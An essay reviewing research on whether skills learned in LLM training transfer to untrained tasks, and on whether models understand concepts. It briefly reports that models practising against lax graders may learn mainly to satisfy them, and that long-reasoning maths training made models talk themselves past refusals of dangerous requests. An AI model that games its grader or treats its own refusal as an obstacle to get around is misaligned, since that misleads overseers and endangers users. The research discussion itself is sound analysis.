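Patel considers two replies. The first is that laboratories need these skills only to build an automated AI researcher, which could then invent a better way to learn. He answers that such a researcher would not need to practice making PowerPoint slides. The second is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at every company. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on skills particular to one workplace. His example is a biologist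 who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at dinner with her said a model could easily learn this. Patel argues that no one would build a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides and then another for its next small task, whereas a new employee would learn both.

The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Suppose a laboratory wants 50 skills, and practising any one of them adds 10 points to that skill and 1 point to each of the others. After practice at all 50, every skill has risen by 59 points, 49 of which came from practising other skills. Yet an Excel environment would still improve a model's Excel skill more than any other single purchase. Direct practice becomes a waste of money only when transfer is nearly complete. Patel has a good case that models don't learn from a few days' experience as a new employee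 does, but everything he describes is compatible with partial transfer.

Human training is also expensive, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an earlier essay by Patel. An American doctor needs a college degree, medical school and a residency, and many other employees cost more than they bring in for years. The reply also quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks people learn at work by something like reinforcement learning, noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Current models are worse at judging their own work and need more attempts to learn the same lesson, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree. Such differences can still affect whether it is worth teaching a model to read one laboratory's slides.

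### The comparison with GPT-2

Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that the environments are not meant to cover every skill, just as pretraining was not meant to cover every way of combining words. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a much broader collection of web pages and began to do tasks it had not been trained on. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect doing a rough linear regression. Reinforcement learning began with competition mathematics, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. Amodei expects transfer to grow with this breadth, as it did in pretraining.

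Patel objected that Amodei was more confident about tasks with checkable results than about planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. If skills transferred freely, it would hardly matter whether a task's results could be checked. Amodei said that Anthropic already sees substantial transfer from checkable tasks to others, but he accepted that it might not reach all of them.

He also said that performance rises with the logarithm of training on a wide variety of tasks, so each tenfold increase in training brings about the same gain. That claim is about tasks the model practises and leaves open how much the model improves on other tasks.

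Mowshowitz mostly sides with Amodei. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he writes that developers need checks to train a model, but that what it learns often works outside the training tasks, though less well. He adds that many tasks that look uncheckable consist of parts that a program can check. He says laboratories build so many environments because they work and learning on the fly doesn't. This largely concedes Patel's premise, but Mowshowitz disputes that AI needs to learn as people do to become broadly capable.

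The analogy with GPT-2 is a reason to expect transfer, but it isn't a measurement of it. Pretraining also got its breadth from the web with little extra effort, while somebody has to build each environment. But Amodei's view is testable. If it is right, adding more kinds of practice should improve a model on kinds it has not practised.

### Practice and description

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) rejects Amodei's analogy and argues that models become good at what they can practise. He cites the environment builder Mechanize, whose engineers each spend about a week on one failure they have seen in a leading model. Reed describes this as building superintelligence "one patch at a time", which is close to Marks's view. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* (2025) offers some support, attributing a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 to better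 environments.

Reed also suggests a reason why models are so good at programming. For most kinds of work, the web contains descriptions and advice but few records of anyone doing the work. Programming is an exception, because the code on the web is the work itself. Learning to negotiate or run a company from the web is more like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Reed gives the example of Dominion, a card game with plenty of published strategy, which Claude can write about much better than it can play.

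He doubts that simulated practice can fill the gap, because it needs a reliable way to score the results. SWE-Bench tests whether models can repair software, and the programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. A model that practises against such a grader may mainly learn to satisfy it.

Reed's account of the data is persuasive, but his main claim depends on what counts as practice. If a model drafts a will well, it may have practised wills, legal writing or just careful reading. If any of these counts, almost every success confirms the claim. Testing it requires training a model on one set of tasks and trying it on others that differ in a known way. Several experiments of this kind had already appeared when Reed wrote that he had seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning gives more than piecemeal gains.

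### Copied steps

Other critics argued in early 2025 that reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, only imitate reasoning. On this view, a model learns which steps usually follow others in its training data and recombines them, without learning what makes them valid. If so, it should do well on familiar problems and fail when a superficial change disrupts the pattern.

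Some evidence suggests that training brings separate skills. Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), and models' scores fell by 1 to 9 points. Adding a detail that seemed relevant but wasn't lowered some models' scores by up to 65 points. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by 17. Zhang and colleagues trained an older model, BERT, on logic puzzles in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2023). BERT was almost perfect on new puzzles generated in the same way, but close to guessing on the harder ones generated by a slightly different method, because it had relied on statistical quirks of the original generator.

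The critics distrusted good test scores too, because they could come from memorised questions or lucky guesses.

Later results have answered this doubt for mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Open problems have no published solutions to memorise. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, but steps that only look right could not have produced results on this scale.

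The model may well have combined known techniques, as mathematicians do, but it had to combine them validly on problems that nobody had solved. This also rules out the simplest form of patching, since no engineer could have supplied the answers. The result is weaker evidence against Reed, because models are trained heavily on mathematics. It also doesn't address the part of the objection about irrelevant details, which are common in everyday requests but rare in formal proofs.

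### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A navigation task used compass directions in training and left and right in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules. Both methods started from the same version of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and used the same amount of computing. The rewards for reinforcement learning came from automatic checks.

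| Test with changed rules | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, in pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, in pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card scores are shares of games solved, and the navigation scores are shares of individual steps that were right. SFT made the model worse in every row. The gains from reinforcement learning are more modest than the paper's title suggests, since the model still failed about 85% of the card games. They also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. The gain on the changed card rules was 0.48 points with one round of checking and 5.99 with ten. Reinforcement learning did much better when only the pictures changed. A model trained on routes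 in New York went from completing 16.7% of routes in other cities to 77.8%.

Reinforcement learning needed SFT too, because the base model's answers rambled too much for the checker to reward them. It also failed when it started from a model with too much SFT, because it could not restore the model's ability to follow new rules.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of SFT's failure to the training prompts. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", so the model could succeed in training without using that part of the instructions. To test whether it was ignoring them, the researchers told the model to use numbers for the moves but ran a version of the game that accepted only the old words, so a model that ignored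 the instructions would succeed.

They then varied the names of the moves during training, added worked reasoning to the examples, or did both. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Numbered moves | Larger grid, two boxes | Old words, despite instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
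| SFT on worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

The ordinary SFT model could still solve the puzzles when the moves were numbered, but it scored 0% because it kept using the old words for them. Varying the names taught it to read the instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles, which needed the worked reasoning.

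However, the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that reinforcement learning had already trained on each task, so SFT was copying some of what reinforcement learning had discovered. The comparison also used a weak version of reinforcement learning, which with Llama solved only 43% of even the familiar puzzles, and the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SFT can generalise with the right examples, but a poor test of which method is better. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also uses the training data to explain the gap between the methods, in models that handle pictures, and proposes filtering the data to narrow it.

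### From mathematics to other subjects

Applying mathematical training to science, programming or conversation is a harder test than handling a new name for "left". *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most that had become good at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

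The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions and rewarded another for correct answers.

| Test | Base model | SFT on mathematics | Reinforcement learning on mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
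| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (truthfulness) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies improved at science, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning improved at programming. The SFT copy became much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal states and next-token probabilities less than SFT did, which makes sense because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers.

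In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion by training for longer. They also started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from a larger model. After one pass through the data, they saw the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. But performance on other subjects often fell and then recovered with further training. After eight passes, the programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, the science score from 44.1% to 63.3% and the instruction score from 64.2% to 68.9%.

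With the same number of updates of the same size, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave better results on nearly every test than one pass through 20,000, so repetition did not simply lead to memorisation. The model's answers were longest when its performance was worst, as if it had first copied the length of the solutions and only later learned to search for an answer.

Ren and colleagues' most useful experiment on transfer replaced the mathematics with Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The worked solutions included trying combinations, abandoning dead ends and checking results, but contained no science or programming. Even so, the science score rose to 53.0% and programming to 43.8%. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. The instruction score fell slightly, to 61.3%.

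Reed could reply that the model had practised searching and checking, which are also useful in science. But if practising an arithmetic game counts as practice for graduate-level science, his position is hardly different from Amodei's.

Qwen models improve at mathematics after many kinds of training, even with random rewards, but here the type of training mattered. Training on short human-written solutions of uneven quality lowered the same model's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4% and didn't help with mathematics. The starting model mattered too. Training on Countdown barely improved the mathematics of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker base model, and the full mathematics course brought little or no benefit to a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. General methods of reasoning seem to carry over mainly when the model already has enough knowledge from pretraining to apply them to.

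Harmful effects also carried over. Ren and colleagues found that training on the long mathematics solutions made all three models they tested more likely to answer dangerous requests. After this training, Qwen3-14B gave reasons for helping, such as that the request was "for educational purposes", in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same mathematics without the long reasoning and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for ways round obstacles and treated its own refusal as another one.

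### Unfamiliar instructions

Researchers can test Amodei's prediction directly with explicit instructions, because they can count the kinds a model has practised. IFEval uses 25 templates, such as a limit on the number of sentences. By 2025, even some models with two billion weights scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new templates. One requires twice as many statements as questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

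Some of the new instructions are harder, so lack of practice doesn't explain all of the lower scores. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore trained models on IFEval's templates and 29 others, none from IFBench, rewarding responses that passed an automatic check. The table compares versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model.

| Version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval (general chat) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
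| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| After SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Released model, with a final stage of verifiable rewards | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| DPO version, then broad practice at instructions | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

Broad training raised the score on unfamiliar instructions by 19 points, as Amodei would predict. The model's score on them was still less than half its score on familiar ones, as Reed might expect. Variety within each kind of instruction also helped. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse with limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on a wider range that included both. Training on prompts with up to five or six instructions helped too, even though no test prompt had more than three.

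This training lowered the model's general chat score from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, a model trained this way tends to obey the rule but write a worse recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward model to restore the balance between following such rules and answering well.

Only the second row shows the effect of a preference-tuning stage. DPO added 8.3 points on familiar instructions, 4.8 on new ones and 8.1 on school mathematics. The improvement looks broad, but we can't tell from the scores alone how many of the preference pairs covered instructions or mathematics. Preference tuning also doesn't always help, since RLHF sharply lowered the IFEval score of one of Nvidia's models.

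### Results from the largest models

These experiments used small models. The leading models are much more capable, but no public result about them separates the effect of preference tuning from the effects of pretraining, verifiable rewards or added computation. Those results can still help show whether the whole process produces broad competence.

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot came closest to a controlled experiment when it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%. The model therefore kept about five sixths of its improvement over its predecessor without the material most directly related to the test.

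This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns each skill separately. But hacking depends heavily on programming and on knowing how computer systems work, and Moonshot had no reason to filter out either subject. A filter can also miss relevant material. The result shows that skill can spread between closely related subjects. Showing that it spreads much further would take a similar experiment with a subject such as negotiation.

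AI agents have also improved at paid work faster than Patel's essay might suggest. He wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the pace optimists predicted, but more useful only at the slow pace others predicted. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 thirteen months later.

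That is a large gain in usefulness, although the model still fell short on most of the projects. The score doesn't show how the model improved. Anthropic could have reached it through a few general advances or through practice at many separate kinds of freelance work.

Correlations between tests are ambiguous in the same way. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has found that models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others, even in different subjects. This could happen because the skills draw on a common ability. It could also happen if a laboratory trained its next model separately in mathematics, programming and law, because the model would improve at all three without any transfer between them. Jagadeesh and colleagues found only a very weak link between scores on different alignment tests, so the pattern doesn't extend to conduct.

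Performance can be very uneven even within one type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that when staff gave the company's agents research tasks in October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Both are technical jobs at the same company, so a single level of general competence poorly predicts what the agents can do.

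The gap could reflect a lack of practice at serving code, as Reed would probably suggest, or serving code may be harder. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' overall success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. To find out how much of an increase like this comes from transfer, a laboratory would have to leave one kind of task out of training and see whether agents improved at it anyway.

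## Whether the result counts as understanding

If a laboratory left negotiation out of training and its agents became good negotiators anyway, skill would have carried over, but people could still disagree about whether the agents understood negotiation. In a 2022 poll of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing, and 49% disagreed (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*).

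Part of the disagreement is about the word, which people use for at least four things. A model that answers questions about tides might understand them in any of these senses:

- Reliable performance: it answers new questions about tides correctly, however people word them.
- Consistent use: its answers fit together. If it explains that the moon pulls the water, it doesn't then write a timetable that ignores the moon.
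- An internal model: something inside the network stands for the position of the moon and the level of the water, and the answers depend on it.
- Reference: the word "tide" in its answers is about actual seawater.

A system can have one of these without the others. A printed tide table is reliable for the harbours it covers, but it contains no model of the moon. A child on a beach who thinks the wind causes the tide is wrong about the cause but is still talking about the tide.

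### Reliable performance

The economist Gary Smith argued in November 2025, in Mind Matters' *Illusions*, that language models do not understand. He was answering a *New Yorker* article in which James Somers asked how convincing an illusion of understanding must be before people stop calling it an illusion. Smith compares the models to a stage magician, whose good mind-reading act is no reason to trust the magician to read minds outside the theatre.

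This is a demand for reliability. Smith tested GPT-5 with a joke by the comedian Will Rogers, who said that when the Okies left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence in both states. The joke works if the people who left were below Oklahoma's average but above California's. If three Oklahomans score 4, 8 and 9 and three Californians score 1, 2 and 3, moving the person who scores 4 to California raises Oklahoma's average from 7 to 8.5 and California's from 2 to 2.5.

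Smith asked GPT-5 to explain the joke six times, starting a new chat each time, and got a wrong explanation five times. One wrong explanation was that California's average rose although the newcomers were less intelligent than Californians, which is impossible. Smith concludes that people understand the joke because they know what an average is, while GPT-5 has only learned which words go with "average".

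Six attempts are enough to show that GPT-5 could confidently get this wrong more than once, but too few to estimate how often. If every attempt had the same chance of failing, five failures in six are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. With only one joke, we also can't tell whether GPT-5 had trouble with averages or with this particular wording. Smith doesn't say whether he had GPT-5 reason at length before answering, and the model is no longer current.

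The failures are also a problem for the view that models only repeat what they have read. By Smith's own estimate, the paradox appears on tens or hundreds of thousands of web pages, so simple repetition should have produced the right answer. A more informative test would use fifty new problems with the same structure, about runners changing teams or patients changing wards, and include some where one of the averages falls.

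Smith also cites ten investment funds run entirely by AI, which returned −1.50% a year on average, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 8.55%. But he doesn't say that the funds used language models, and beating the stock market is a poor test of whether a system understands what an average is.

GPT-5 explained the joke correctly once, so preference tuning could make that explanation more likely and perhaps improve its answers to similar problems. But labellers would first have to notice the error in the wrong explanation, which is fluent and half right. A labeller who doesn't work through the averages might well approve it.

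Correct answers can also be misleading evidence of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads an argument and picks which of two statements fits it. BERT did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the data to remove these clues, BERT's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Preference tuning can teach similar shortcuts, such as writing longer answers because the reward model favours them. A model should therefore count as reliable only if it succeeds on questions where the likely shortcuts fail.

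### Consistent use of a concept

Teachers rarely need to ask a student hundreds of questions about one concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a short exam works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

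They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives each relevant piece of text a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any human interpretation that is right on all of S is right everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if

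f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The model is confused even though it passes a test that no confused person could pass. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases using definitions as the keystone. Seven models each defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled Reddit posts for psychological biases.

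The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly. Guessing would give 50% in the first column.

| Model | Misjudged an example | Failed to write one | Failed to edit one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
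| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published rates for the first task are twice the actual error rates, because Mancoridis and colleagues scale them so that guessing gives a rate of 1. An overall rate of 0.55 means that the models were right about 72% of the time, though readers may take it to mean that they were wrong more often than right.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then correctly judged that its own lines didn't rhyme. This looks more like several inconsistent abilities than a mistaken idea of rhyme. A second, automated procedure also found high rates of the problem, and those rates are only lower limits.

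The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one, and a reader who knows what a sonnet is may write a bad one. If people often fail in this way too, a definition isn't a keystone, and the models' failures are less strange than the name suggests. Some of the tasks also require more than understanding the concept. A model processes tokens and never hears a rhyme, so it may fail to write one for the same reason a deaf poet might. Deciding whether a Reddit post shows a bias is also partly a matter of opinion.

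The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, since it doesn't compare base models with their tuned versions. Tuning could narrow the gap between explaining a concept and using it if labellers judged both. It could also widen the gap, because an explanation is pleasant to read and easy to check, while checking whether a game has a dominant strategy takes work. Labellers who see one answer at a time will not notice that it contradicts another. Developers could pair a prompt asking for a definition with one asking for an application, and reward answers that agree.

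### A model of the subject

Mitchell and Krakauer say human understanding rests on concepts, which they describe as compact mental models of causes and effects. These concepts need little data and let people predict what would happen if something changed. Many sceptics think language models have only a vast store of correlations between words. For instance, a language model can use the word "tickle" correctly without having felt the sensation.

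There is some evidence that language models learn more than correlations between words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) discusses Othello-GPT, a small network that other researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Its training data didn't include the board or the rules, but probes found internal states that recorded whether each square was the player's, the opponent's or empty. When researchers changed the state for one square from "yours" to "mine", the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. So its predictions depended on an internal model of the board.

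The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière give a reason to expect this. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. They add that this probably works only in limited areas such as Othello, which, unlike most conversation, has fixed rules and a fixed set of squares. But they also cite an experiment in which GPT-3 was shown some colour words paired with numerical colour codes and then gave good codes for other colour words. This suggests that GPT-3 represented colour words in an arrangement somewhat like that of the colours themselves.

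All of this came from predicting text. Labellers' choices contain too little information to build a model of a subject from scratch. InstructGPT's labellers ranked at most nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine items carries at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, so all their rankings together carry at most about 76 kilobytes, less than the text of a short novel. Those choices can still matter a lot if they change how the model uses what it already represents, as post-training did for statements with "not". Reinforcement learning might also build new structure through practice, though the best evidence for that comes from training with verifiable rewards.

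### Form without meaning

The best-known argument that text can't be enough for understanding comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. A model trained on text has access to the expressions, which they call form, but not to the intentions or to the things people are talking about. They argue that the model can't work out the intentions from form alone, so more text doesn't help.

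They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages without ever seeing what they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may sound right, but it doesn't know what words like "coconut" refer to.

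Bender and Koller expected the octopus to reveal its lack of understanding when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This weakens Bender and Koller's prediction but not their argument about meaning, since a good answer could still mean something only to the islander who reads it.

However, the argument treats form as independent of the world, when the world affects which words people put together. The Othello network learned to represent the board from written moves alone. With preference tuning, the octopus would also learn from more than the patterns in old messages, because the islanders could reject every message that led to a collapsed catapult.

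### Feedback as a link to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this last point into an argument that preference tuning can give a model's internal states reference. They draw on theories that explain reference in animals by what evolution or learning selected. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so.
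2. The function of a state is whatever explains why selection kept it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping kept animals with hearts alive, so pumping is its function.
3. A model's states carry information about the world indirectly, through text that people wrote. Most people's knowledge of enriched uranium is indirect too, but they can still talk about it.
4. Next-token prediction rewards only a match with the text. Preference tuning adds standards such as factual accuracy, and the facts decide whether an answer meets them.
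5. Tuning therefore keeps some states because they track the facts. Tracking the facts becomes their function, and the answers they produce refer to the world as well.

Suppose a labeller prefers an answer that names Canberra as the capital of Australia to one that names Sydney. Training strengthens the internal states that made the Canberra answer more likely. If those states carried information about where the Australian government sits, training kept them because of a fact about Australia. When the model later answers "Sydney", it is wrong by a standard established in its own training, whether or not any reader notices.

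Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that this doesn't amount to understanding. Neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps the two conditions in the first step and argues that language models can meet both without a body or a camera.

Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 posed the original problem of how symbols get their meaning, objected to the comparison with uranium. In *Vector Grounding?*, a reply he wrote after only skimming the paper, Harnad (2023) accepts that people learn most words through other words. But he thinks some words must get their meaning directly, from recognising and handling the things they name. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 such words would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary. A person who learns about uranium already knows "metal" and "heavy" from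 experience, whereas a language model has no such words to start from. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that a link to a sensory image only connects one representation to another, and that something still has to connect the image to the world. Better models won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what reference requires.

A more practical problem with the fourth and fifth steps is that labellers reward what seems true to them. Suppose labellers hold the right belief about 90 of 100 questions and share a misconception about the other 10. A network would be rewarded 90 times if its states tracked the truth, and 100 times if they tracked what labellers believe. If it can form either kind of state, training favours the second.

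Coelho Mollo and Millière can point out that a state doesn't need to be accurate to have a function. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves, including pellets, yet its detector has the function of finding flies, because flies fed its ancestors and pellets didn't. In preference-based fine-tuning, however, a falsehood that a labeller believes earns the model the same reward as a truth, so the history that is supposed to determine the function includes rewards for both.

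Even if this objection is right, the states might still refer to something, since labellers' beliefs are part of the world too. A state that tracks those beliefs might refer to what people think about Australia rather than to Australia itself. How serious the problem is depends on the labelling. Truth best explains which answers won when labellers look facts up or make different mistakes that cancel out, but not when they all share a misconception or can't see the evidence. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to areas where the tuning emphasised accuracy, and it probably also needs to be limited to areas where the labellers could check the answers.

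By the same reasoning, verifiable rewards should create a firmer link, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But that link would mostly be to programs and numbers rather than to things like cats or coastlines. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models trained to control robots are an interesting case, because their training depends on whether an action has the intended effect.

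Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that even careful labellers can't pass on their connection to the world. A labeller compares a text with her own beliefs, and the model receives a number that makes similar texts more or less likely. The frog that detects flies is the same frog that eats or starves, whereas in RLHF one system has contact with the world and a different one is trained. In his example, settlers take a language model to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently because outside is now deadly, but the model keeps recommending a walk in the fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

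The example works better against a model that has only been pretrained than against one tuned on preferences, because the settlers could reject the advice about fresh air and tune the model on their choices. Its answers would then change because of conditions on Mars, before anyone had written a book there. The settlers would still supply the connection, as Cojocariu would say, but pupils also depend on teachers for most of what they know about distant places, so this dependence can't by itself rule out reference.

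The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd for fine-tuning to determine whether a model has reference, because the procedure is fairly marginal and isn't the main reason models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account does allow for this, since they hold that even a brief history of learning can begin to give states a function. Post-training has also become much less marginal since 2024.

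*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It holds that any reference in language models derives, through language, from human dealings with the world, but that training can turn what the models inherit into stable structures that affect their output. This seems to be the most the evidence supports.

### Feedback as conversation

Some linguists think RLHF matters for a different reason, which is that it gives a model an idealised form of the feedback that pretraining lacks. Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, compare a pretrained model to a sponge that soaks up language passively. Children learn by talking to people who nod, smile, look puzzled or ask what they meant. Adults may need feedback too, since people in experiments with artificial languages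 learned some complex structures only when they were told whether their answers were right.

To test whether human feedback changes a model's language, researchers used sentences in which people often choose the wrong verb. After "The dog with the cats", many people continue with "are", because "cats" is the nearest noun. The researchers compared people's accuracy on nine types of sentence with that of davinci, an untuned GPT-3 model, and text-davinci-003, which was tuned with RLHF.

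The untuned model did very well on the sentence type that people found hardest, but badly on several types with relative clauses, such as "The dogs who ate the cakes". Across the nine types, its accuracy was effectively uncorrelated with people's (−0.04). The tuned model behaved more like people and made some of their characteristic mistakes.

Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and say only that RLHF was "seemingly" the main difference between the two models. OpenAI also used SFT to train such models, so imitating examples might have caused the change. Making the mistakes people make with "is" and "are" is a sign of humanlike language use, but not necessarily of a better grasp of grammar.

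The comparison with conversation is also loose. A child who asks for "the round one" and gets a ball instead of a plate finds out whether she was understood. Ordinary RLHF gives the model no information about why people preferred another answer. The argument does support a modest claim about consistent use, namely that feedback can bring a model's use of words closer to the habits of the people who judge it. It could support a claim about reference if the feedback came from people who had acted on the model's words and seen what happened.

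### What tests can settle

Mitchell still thinks that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a Quanta Magazine podcast episode from August 2026, she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. She also discusses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to small, unintended movements by the people who questioned it. The example is especially relevant to preference tuning, which trains a model directly on signs of people's approval.

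Her proposal would improve tests of reliability and consistency. If a model explains the Will Rogers joke but fails when the Okies are replaced with hospital patients, its performance isn't reliable. If it also defines an average correctly, it isn't using the concept consistently. To fail in this way often enough is to lack these two sorts of understanding.

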